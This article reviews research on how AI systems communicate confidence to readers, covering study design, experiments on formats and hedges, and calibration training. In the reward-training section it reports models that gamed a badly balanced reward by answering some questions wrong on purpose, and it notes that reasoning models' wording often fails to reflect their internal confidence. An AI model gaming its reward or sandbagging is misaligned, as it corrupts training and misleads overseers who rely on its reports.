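A misreading matters in practice if it changes what someone does. Suppose checking an answer takes three minutes, and relying on a wrong one wastes ten. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p wastes 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile only when p is below 70%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right isn't worth checking, because accepting it wastes only two minutes on average. If the model calls that answer "likely" and a reader takes this to mean 65%, the reader will check it and lose an extra minute on average.

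The table shows how often this would happen with three messages about the same answer, if readers' estimates followed a bell curve.

| Readers' estimates of an 80% chance | Expected squared error | Share who check needlessly | Average time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 0.16 | 0% | 0 minutes |
| Average 80%, standard deviation 15 points | 0.1825 | 25% | 0.25 minutes |
| Average 65%, standard deviation 15 points | 0.205 | 63% | 0.63 minutes |

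In the second row, readers are right on average, but a quarter of them still check an answer they should have accepted. Ambiguity causes the opposite error when an answer is only 60% likely to be right, because readers who take the word to mean 75% will accept it without checking.

A reader with a larger squared error can still make the better decision. The squared error in judging p, (b − p)², is about three times as large for a reader who puts an 80% answer at 99% as for one who puts it at 69%, but only the second makes the wrong decision here. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold a person might use, so it suits a chatbot whose users face many kinds of decision. If all the users face the same decision, as reviewers in one office might, researchers should also measure the consequences of their mistakes.

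### Other measures

Researchers have used many other measures of how people respond to an AI system's confidence, but each leaves out something that matters for choosing a format.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | How much worse calibrated readers' estimates are than the model's internal confidence | Whether readers are too trusting or too doubtful |
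| Discrimination gap | How much worse readers are than the model's internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones | Whether the estimates are close to the true probabilities |
| Recall | Whether readers remember the figure or word | Whether they know what it means |
| Solving a Bayes problem | Whether readers can work out a posterior probability | Whether they understand a single statement of confidence, which needs no such calculation |
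| Self-reported understanding | How well readers think they understood | Misunderstandings they haven't noticed |
| Trust | How far people say they trust the system | What they do with its advice |
| Reliance | How far people follow the advice | Whether following it was sensible |
| Over-reliance | How often people follow advice that is wrong | Whether they had good reason to follow it |
| Decision quality | How accurate or costly the final decisions are | Whether understanding, luck or prior knowledge explains the result |

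Steyvers and colleagues introduced the first two measures for language models. For the calibration gap, they used the expected calibration error. Calculating it means sorting estimates into bands, such as 60% to 80%, and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. The error is the average size of these differences, with more weight on bands that contain more estimates.

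Each participant judged only 40 answers, so Steyvers's group calculated this error for all the participants together. Pooling can hide individual mistakes. Suppose one person says 70% for answers that are right half the time, and another says 70% for answers that are right 90% of the time. If each gives that rating to the same number of answers, the pooled data will show that 70% of the answers were right, and both people will seem perfectly calibrated.

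To measure the discrimination gap, the researchers calculated an AUC for each participant. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so someone who gives every right answer 52% and every wrong answer 51% gets a perfect score. Two people can also interpret the same words differently and get the same AUC. One may take "likely" and "very likely" to mean 60% and 70%, and the other 80% and 95%, but both put the answers in the same order.

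Self-reports are weak evidence because people who have misunderstood a message often don't know it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed how researchers evaluate people's use of AI advice in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. They warn that measured and self-reported understanding don't always agree, because people can believe they understand a model better than they do. They also found that many papers didn't provide their questionnaires, which makes the results hard to interpret or repeat.

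The skin-cancer study shows how self-reports and behaviour can point to different conclusions. Cao and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they had understood the AI's confidence. The average was 3.54 for those who saw counts, and 3.31 and 3.77 for the two groups who saw a single number. These differences were not significant, but the researchers thought people who saw counts had responded more appropriately to the AI's confidence.

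Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Lai and colleagues stress that one doesn't determine the other. A person may follow advice she distrusts because she is short of time, or ignore advice she trusts because she is surer of her own judgement. More trust isn't always better, so a good format should make people trust an answer given with 90% confidence more than one given with 60%.

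Researchers often measure reliance by how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. This overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have given the same answer anyway. A better method is to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then count how often those who disagreed switch to it.

Estimates of over-reliance differ greatly depending on whether researchers count all final answers that match the AI's wrong suggestions or only those where people switched to them. In Cao's study, participants' final answers agreed with 73% of the AI's wrong suggestions, but many participants had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Participants initially disagreed with a wrong suggestion 86 times, and they switched to it in 46 of those cases (53%).

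Even with the better measure, researchers judge people's decisions in hindsight. In the earlier example, a user who accepts every answer given at a well-calibrated 80% makes the best decision available. One in five of those answers will still be wrong, and a researcher who looks only at outcomes will count each acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance.

Decision quality is the measure closest to what users care about, but it can stay the same when people understand more. Steyvers's group found that better estimates didn't lead to more accurate final answers. The participants had little knowledge of their own, so when they doubted an answer, they could do little more than guess. An experiment can show the value of understanding only if people can use it, for example by paying to have an answer checked.

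### A fair comparison of formats

A trial that compares percentages, simple frequencies and words could use 40 answers from one model, ten each at 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% confidence. Five, six, eight and nine of the answers in these sets would be right, respectively, so that the model's accuracy matched its confidence. Every participant would read the same answers, and only the format of the confidence would differ. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Even a reader who knows the exact probability that each answer is right has an expected squared error of 0.25 on the 50% answers and 0.09 on the 90% answers, so a format tested on easier questions would have an unfair advantage.

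The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one format. If participants chose their own, those who are good with numbers might choose percentages, which would make percentages look better than they are. Each participant should also see only one format, because someone who has read "80%" may use it to interpret "likely" later.

If researchers chose "likely" for 80% and most people took it to mean 65%, words could do worse than the other formats just because of that choice. In a fair trial, researchers would first ask a separate group what percentage various words mean to them, then pick the words whose average answers are closest to the four confidence levels. Any remaining disadvantage would come mainly from differences in how people interpret the same word, which are harder to reduce by choosing another word.

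Participants would estimate the probability that each answer was right, then either accept the answer or pay for a check. The estimate alone would favour percentages, because people could copy "80" from the screen without thinking. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that people do better when the question's wording matches the format of the data, so half of each group could give their estimates as percentages and the other half as numbers out of 100. Everyone would have the same choice between accepting and checking.

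To make the choice matter, participants would start with a sum of money and lose 10 pence for each wrong answer they accepted and 3 pence for each check. As in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile below 70%, so the best strategy is to check the 50% and 60% answers and accept the rest. The researchers could then calculate how much more each person's choices would lose on average than the best strategy. They would withhold the check results until the end, so that nobody could learn during the trial what "likely" meant. Real users do learn this way, and a second trial with immediate feedback could show how quickly a format's disadvantage fades.

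An experiment in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this design. In it, 600 people made decisions, such as whether a student would pass a class, with help from an AI system's prediction. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and compared four graphical displays of the system's uncertainty. They also recorded response times to check that nobody had become more accurate simply by taking longer.

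Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays, but all of them were pictures, so we can't tell from this result whether people need words, percentages or frequencies. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 5, but these ratings don't measure what probability they took from the display. They also received a flat payment, as did participants in the studies by Cao's and Steyvers's groups.

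### Testing the difference between formats

Forty estimates from one person provide less information than one estimate from each of 40 people, because someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% will probably do so again on the next question. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of a study that measures 10 people twice and looks for a correlation. With 10 people, the correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, but a researcher who wrongly treats the 20 measurements as independent needs only 0.44.

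The distortion can be much larger when each person gives many answers. Suppose 50 readers of one format give 40 estimates each, and lasting differences between readers account for 30% of the variation. Those 2,000 estimates measure the group's average only as precisely as 2,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 160, independent estimates would. Researchers can avoid the mistake by calculating one score per participant, or by using a mixed-effects model, which can allow for each person's tendency to give high or low estimates.

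Researchers also have to test the formats against each other. They often find a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another, and conclude that the groups differ. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* shows why this is wrong, using the example of two estimated effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

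Cao and colleagues divided 50 participants among four displays and tested, for each display, whether people were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. The link was significant for the display with counts (p < 0.001) but not for the other three, so they concluded that only counts had helped people adjust their reliance. They didn't directly test the difference between displays, though it was large and such a test might have confirmed it. Each of the four tests also treated about 100 choices by roughly a dozen people as independent. A later analysis allowed for repeated choices by the same person, but it didn't test whether the effect of the AI's confidence depended on the display.

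A direct test would analyse all the groups together and estimate how much the effect differs between formats. For the trial described above, it would compare participants' average squared errors and average losses. The researchers could also compare participants' average estimates for the 80% answers. If these averages had a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial would need about 190 participants per format for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

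The same rule applies to numeracy. Participants would take a short numeracy test, and the researchers would check directly whether the difference between formats depended on the score. A significant difference among people with high numeracy and none among the rest would not be enough to show that it did. Detecting a difference that is five points larger in one half of the sample than in the other takes about four times as many people as detecting a five-point difference overall.

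If a trial finds no significant difference, a confidence interval can show whether the formats are nearly equal or the trial was too small to tell. With 190 people per format, the interval for the difference in average estimates would extend about three points either side of the measured difference. If that measured difference were zero, the researchers could be fairly sure that any real difference in the averages was no more than about three points.

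## How people act on AI advice in each format

Existing experiments on AI advice lack many features of the trial described above. Most compare showing the AI's confidence with not showing it, or one picture of it with another, and very few compare percentages with counts or words. But unlike most research on formats, they record how people respond to an AI's advice.

Earlier studies gave designers little reason to expect percentages to help much. Cao and colleagues cite two experiments in which an AI's stated confidence hardly changed how much people relied on it, even though one of them compared confidence below 30% with confidence above 70%. In another experiment, people followed an AI more when they saw any figure for its accuracy, even 50% on a question with two possible answers. Cao and colleagues also cite a study in which a frequency display helped people match their trust to the AI's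 reliability but did not improve their decisions.

### Counts and percentages in the skin-cancer study

In the 2024 study by Cao's group, 50 people judged whether the moles in 15 photographs were benign or cancerous. Most were students recruited through local newsletters and mailing lists, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. They first learned five warning signs. For each photograph, they gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer, without being told whether they were right.

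The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first showed only the AI's suggestion. The second added the AI's raw confidence as a single number, which averaged 88%, and the third added a calibrated number instead, which averaged 80%. The fourth showed the calibrated confidence as counts, using the faulty calculation described earlier. The table covers cases where people at first disagreed with the AI.

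| Display | Initial disagreements | Did switching rise with the AI's confidence? | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 76 | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 91 | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 105 | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated counts | 103 | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only people who saw counts switched more readily when the AI was more confident. But they followed wrong suggestions about as often as everyone else, and the differences in the last column are not significant (p = 0.72).

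Both results can be true, because the AI was sometimes wrong with high confidence. It made three mistakes, with raw confidence of 94%, 82% and 64%. The 94% mistake was on a cancer that 86% of participants had recognized before they saw the AI's advice. Someone who understood the AI's confidence perfectly would have had good reason to give up that right answer. Three mistakes are also too few to show whether a format reduces over-reliance in general.

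Participants' first answers were right 53% of the time and their final answers 67% of the time, well below the 80% that the AI scored alone. They disagreed with the AI 375 times. They switched to its answer in 154 of the 289 cases where it was right and in 46 of the 86 where it was wrong. Both rates are 53%, so overall their choices didn't separate good advice from bad. Over-reliance explains only part of the gap between their final score and the AI's, because they gave up 46 right answers but kept 135 wrong ones.

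Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, but a missed cancer is worse. Participants seem to have agreed, since they first called 59% of the moles cancerous when only 20% were. After they saw the AI's suggestions, false alarms fell from 321 to 215, while missed cancers hardly changed, from 32 to 34.

The finding about counts is promising but uncertain. Everyone judged the same 15 photographs, and people who saw no confidence information showed no such pattern, so the photographs probably don't explain it. But the tests didn't compare the displays directly or account for each person giving several answers, so a few participants who paid close attention to the counts could have produced the whole effect.

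Changes in people's own confidence give counts some further support. When participants agreed with a wrong suggestion, their confidence rose by 13 points on average if they saw no AI confidence and by 10 points if they saw the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points if they saw counts. This comparison rests on only 72 answers.

In an analysis of all four displays together, calibrated percentages pushed people most strongly towards the AI's answer overall. The odds of switching were 4.2 times as high as with no confidence display (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14.3), compared with 2.5 times for counts (0.7 to 8.3). With only 50 participants, these estimates are too imprecise to settle which format people follow more. Participants who said they were familiar with statistics also switched more often. Cao and colleagues suggest that the others may have had trouble interpreting the AI's confidence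 and ignored or misused it.

Researchers don't seem to have repeated this comparison of counts and percentages for AI advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) still calls the evidence for frequencies inconclusive and cites the skin-cancer study.

### Showing uncertainty or leaving it out

The 2023 experiments by Marusich and colleagues were much larger. In the first, 445 people each made 40 two-choice decisions based on census, credit or student records. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. People who saw the prediction did far better than those without help, and those who also saw the uncertainty did slightly better still (p = 0.049). Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

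The benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers estimated uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the model's predictions varied. They then used the correct answers to make sure the displayed uncertainty was accurate, which they acknowledge isn't possible in normal use. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to rely on the display.

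Few people scored higher than the AI, even when they saw how uncertain it was. Seven of the 148 who saw its uncertainty did so, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its predictions. Participants had the same records as the AI, so they had little to add.

The four displays in the second experiment showed either a single estimate or a range, using either a needle on a scale or a set of dots. Marusich and colleagues had expected ranges to help more than single estimates, and dots to show a range better than a needle. But all four displays led to much the same accuracy, so once the information was good, how they displayed it seems to have mattered little.

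In other settings, displaying uncertainty has mainly made people more cautious. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, gave 240 people an AI's predictions of health insurance costs. Those who also saw a statement of how uncertain the predictions were relied on them less, especially when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data rather than gaps in what the model had learned. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who used forecasts to schedule nurses felt less confident in their decisions when they could see how uncertain the forecasts were. Also showing them the forecasts' past performance didn't significantly restore their confidence. How confident they felt was unrelated to how well they did the task.

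Lower reliance is an improvement only if people mostly reject the bad advice. Lower confidence helps only if they were too confident before.

### Hedging words in chatbot answers

Words can strongly affect whether people accept an answer, at least when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues tested dozens of opening phrases in an imaginary trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% after both "I'm fairly sure it's" and the unhedged "I would answer it's", so people may take an answer with no hedge as fairly confident.

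The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. They are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between 52% and 68% could easily be chance. Participants also had no real chatbot answers to assess, so the phrases must have mattered more than they would in normal use.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in complete answers. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects.

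This is some of the best evidence that hedging can improve decisions. But a phrase that makes people stop and think in one experiment may lose its effect when they see it every day. Users will also have no reason to take hedges seriously if a chatbot hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones.

People's confidence in an AI's answer depends on its length as well as its hedges. Steyvers and colleagues combined three levels of stated sureness with three lengths of explanation. For all three models they tested, people's confidence rose with each step from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". It also rose with length. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest version had about nine and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better with the long explanations (an average AUC of 0.54)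 than with the shortest version (0.57). A long answer may therefore undo part of the effect of a hedge at its start.

Steyvers's group found that people made better estimates when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but these people had also seen many mismatches. Users of a chatbot with consistently reliable wording might learn to rely on it more than these participants did.

Explaining why an AI is unsure may add less than people who favor words over numbers hope. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI whose certainty varied. They were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. An explanation could still help people decide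 what to check, but neither measure would detect that.

### Marking a whole answer or its parts

A single warning on a long answer doesn't show where the problem is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed markings would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The last group saw words shaded in darker red the less sure the model was of them. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

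| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out.

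The diagram of reasoning steps made people less likely to check the AI's answers. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper gives much lower rates in a separate analysis. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had already summarized the key information. People who saw the diagram checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers.

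Detailed markings may still help. The displays differed in both their measure of uncertainty and their design, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models. Some scores may therefore have been too uninformative to help in any format.

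*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

People may need more help choosing what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists the most doubtful points in a long answer, with a reason for each doubt and a suggested way to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen regular users of language models tried both and could make up to five checks per answer.

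With the sentence labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They took 29 minutes to finish with the labels and 22 with U-Lens. Their judgements about the points they checked were right 63% of the time with the labels and 73% with U-Lens, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The two systems also differed in so many ways that we can't tell which feature saved people time.

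### Labels, percentages and traffic lights

The largest experiment compared words with percentages more directly. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. Below the answer, some people saw a label for high or low confidence, the same information in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw a sentence expressing confidence alongside source icons, only the icons, or neither.

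People rated answers marked as low confidence only slightly less accurate than those marked as high confidence (an average of 3.62 versus 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5). They trusted answers with percentages slightly less than those with labels, but these averages combine the high and low versions, so they don't show which format people understood better. Comparing the gap between high- and low-confidence ratings across formats is a better test. For perceived accuracy, that gap wasn't significantly larger in any of the four formats that expressed confidence.

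Participants saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare an 85% answer with a 30% one or learn how reliable the figures were. They also had nothing at stake and gave ratings instead of making decisions. The display might matter more to someone who had to choose which of ten answers to check.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest another reason for the weak effect. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Most of the eight still preferred percentages to labels. But in a separate survey of 1,000 American users, asking a chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

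Markus and colleagues compared numbers with traffic lights in an office task. They asked 104 people to match ten customer emails with the right reply from a list of eight. An AI ranked the replies and marked each with either a decimal score or a coloured light. It ranked the right reply first for eight of the emails and second for the other two. Overall, people chose the right reply 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights.

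The formats did lead to different results on three of the emails. On one, the AI gave its first choice 0.50 and its second 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. The second reply was right, and 51 of the 53 people who saw decimals chose it, compared with 43 of the 51 who saw lights. The red light may have discouraged people from choosing it. On another email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. The right reply was chosen by 45 of the 51 people who saw lights and 35 of the 53 who saw decimals. Two lights of the same colour may have prompted people to read both replies, while the decimals may have made one reply look better.

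If this explanation is right, traffic lights can help or mislead depending on where the designer puts the boundary between colours. But the evidence for the explanation is weak. The researchers ran a separate test for each of nine emails, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests. The paper is also inconsistent about which two emails the AI got wrong.

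### When better understanding leads to better decisions

Some of these effects appear in several experiments, but others rest on just one.

| Effect | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Stated doubt makes people less confident or less willing to follow the AI | Kim and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, Asrzad and colleagues, and weakly Warren and colleagues |
| People often accept wrong answers even when they can see the AI's uncertainty | Cao and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues |
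| Different displays of the same confidence lead to similar results overall | Marusich and colleagues, Markus and colleagues, Warren and colleagues |
| People follow the AI's confidence when they see counts but not percentages | Cao and colleagues only |
| Doubt in the first person works better than impersonal doubt | Kim and colleagues only |
| Longer explanations raise confidence without helping people spot errors | Steyvers and colleagues only |
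| Shading uncertain words makes people agree with the AI more | Villavicencio and colleagues only |

Telling people how sure an AI is changes their confidence or reliance more often than it improves their decisions. Marusich's participants became slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty, and Kim's did better with first-person hedges. But Steyvers's participants became better at judging the model's answers without choosing better answers themselves, and the medical displays that Villavicencio's group tested didn't help people get more questions right.

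Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on half of its answers and 55% of the time on the rest, and its stated confidence distinguishes the two groups. Someone who always follows it will be right 72.5% of the time. The value of knowing its confidence depends on what that person can do with the doubtful answers:

| How often the person is right without the AI | Best use of its confidence | Result |
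|---|---|---|
| 53%, guessing much as in the skin-cancer study | Follow every answer | 72.5% |
| 60%, with some knowledge of the subject | Follow the 90% answers and ignore the rest | 75% |
| 95%, after looking the answer up | Follow the 90% answers and look up the rest | 92.5% |

Even if both people understood the AI's confidence perfectly, the first would gain nothing and the second only 2.5 percentage points, a difference most experiments would be too small to detect. The example leaves out what people can gain by combining their own evidence with the AI's, as they might have done with the cancer that most of them recognized. But it shows why the AI's confidence is most useful to people who have a good way to check its answers.

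Steyvers's participants had no way to check the model's answers. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model was right in 39%. People in the medical experiment could search the web, but the model's confidence scores were too high to be a good guide to when they should.

People can also make better decisions when they have a less accurate idea of how sure the AI is. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers exaggerated an AI's confidence, based on how people respond to advice. Participants' final answers were more accurate than when they saw calibrated confidence. This could happen whenever people give good advice too little weight, as they often did in the skin-cancer study.

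Exaggerating confidence reduces trust when users find a mistake. In the experiment by Warren's group, trust fell most when people learned that an answer marked as high confidence was wrong. A 17-year-old interviewee said that after such a mistake he would "probably not use AI again".

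## Training models to state confidence that readers understand

A display can only show the confidence that a model supplies, so developers also try to train models to state it better. They can aim for calibration, where stated confidence matches how often the model is right, or for faithful expression, where it matches the model's internal confidence. They can also train models to word their statements so that readers infer the right probability.

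A model can be calibrated and faithful and still mislead its readers. Suppose its internal confidence in a group of answers is 60%, and 60% of them are right. It introduces each one with "likely", the word that *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* assigns to confidence between 55% and 70%. On that scale, the word is both faithful and calibrated. But in the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, readers took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In the earlier example, an answer was worth checking if it had less than a 70% chance of being right, so the average reader would accept these answers when they should check them.

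### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For questions with known answers, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores as high as an answer the model knows, and overconfidence isn't penalized. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a penalty based on the Brier score.

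Their model reads a question, reasons about it, gives an answer, discusses how sure it should be and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the correct one and calculates the reward:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if wrong = −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so honest confidence earns the most. The term p² gives the model a reason to choose the answer that is most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance, the rewards are:

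| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The penalty would not work alone. A model could avoid it by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest attempt at this question would lose 0.24 on average. The extra point for a right answer removes that incentive only if the penalty isn't too heavy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty can have at most the weight that Damani's group gave it. At twice that weight, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Using the logarithmic score instead of the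 Brier score creates the same problem below about 65%. In experiments by Tan's group, models with badly balanced rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not be sure of some answers. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

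| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC | Calibration error on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The Brier penalty made it almost perfectly calibrated on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. But on the other question sets, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. Users could not take its percentages literally on a new subject.

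Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip its written discussion of uncertainty, its calibration error on the familiar questions rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same reward in a different algebraic form and also reports much lower confidence in wrong answers with no loss of accuracy.

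Developers can design a reward that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence but is still highest, on average, when a model states its true confidence. Under one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, a model that states 80% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct loses about twice as much reward, on average, as one that states 40%. Because training is never perfect, models that learn from such a reward tend to err towards too little confidence. That might suit a medical chatbot, where false confidence does more harm than an unnecessary check.

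### Matching words to internal confidence

Calibration training needs questions with known answers. Training for faithful expression does not, because the model's own behaviour supplies the target. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method with five steps for making the training data:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Split each response into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step for their short trivia answers, nearly all of which made only one claim.
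3. Count how many of the other responses agree with each claim, or at least don't contradict it. If 7 of the other 9 do, the model's confidence in the claim is 78%.
4. Look up the matching phrase in a fixed table, which gives "quite likely" for 70% to 80%.
5. Have another model work the phrase into the sentence, or simply add "It is quite likely" at the end.

The researchers then trained the original model on these hedged responses, so that it would hedge suitably without answering each question ten times. Making the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half hours on one processor.

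The researchers used GPT-5 to judge how sure each answer sounded and compared that with the model's internal confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and wording unrelated to internal confidence gets about 0.5. On trivia questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when they asked it to hedge. After training, it scored 0.73 with phrases at the end and 0.78 with phrases inside the sentence. Across three sets of questions, training lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

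A numerical version scored slightly higher, at 0.81. For this version, the researchers added a component that predicted the model's confidence directly from its internal activity, rather than having the model write percentages. They suggest that it may have scored higher partly because nobody had to convert its numbers back from words. The result shows that numbers are about as easy to learn as words, but not which of them people understand better.

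In another test, the researchers replaced every phrase in the table, using "reasonably possible" for 55% to 70% and "good chance" for 70% to 80%. The score was 0.80, about the same as before, but they had also given GPT-5 the new definitions. A high score therefore shows that the model follows its table, even if people would interpret the words differently.

Some of the trained model's answers would puzzle a reader. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. That is faithful, because the model had little confidence in the name, but it sounds like a denial instead of a weak guess. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would convey the same low probability and make clear why the name is there. On the main set of questions, 34% of the model's answers contained "impossible" and another 20% contained "almost impossible".

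Faithful expression is also hard to define for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the individual steps of these chains for seven models, including versions with and without reasoning training. The reasoning models generally scored between 0.64 and 0.78 on a slightly different version of the same scale.

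Reasoning training made models sound less sure but did not lower their internal confidence. After Llama 3.1 8B learned from long reasoning examples, the confidence conveyed by its wording on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. People who oversee a model by reading its reasoning should therefore be careful about treating hesitation and self-correction as signs of doubt. Prompts that had made other models more faithful improved the reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed their faithfulness.

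Gani and colleagues measured internal confidence in three ways, which often gave different results for the same text. The correlation between a model's wording and its internal confidence was 0.63 when they used token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they regenerated each step and checked whether it stayed the same. A developer who wants a model's wording to reflect its internal confidence has to decide which of these measures the wording should match.

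Reasoning can still improve the final answer's wording. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges matched its accuracy better when it reasoned for longer. This doesn't conflict with the result from Gani's group, who compared each step with the model's internal confidence rather than with accuracy. Tao's group also found that simply asking models to hedge when unsure lowered Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 on one set of factual questions, but hardly changed GPT-5's.

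### Rewarding the reader's estimate

None of these methods checks what a person takes from the answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the reader's understanding the goal. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition suits long answers, which contain many claims and have no single confidence to check. It also lets the model express doubt in any way that leads to good forecasts.

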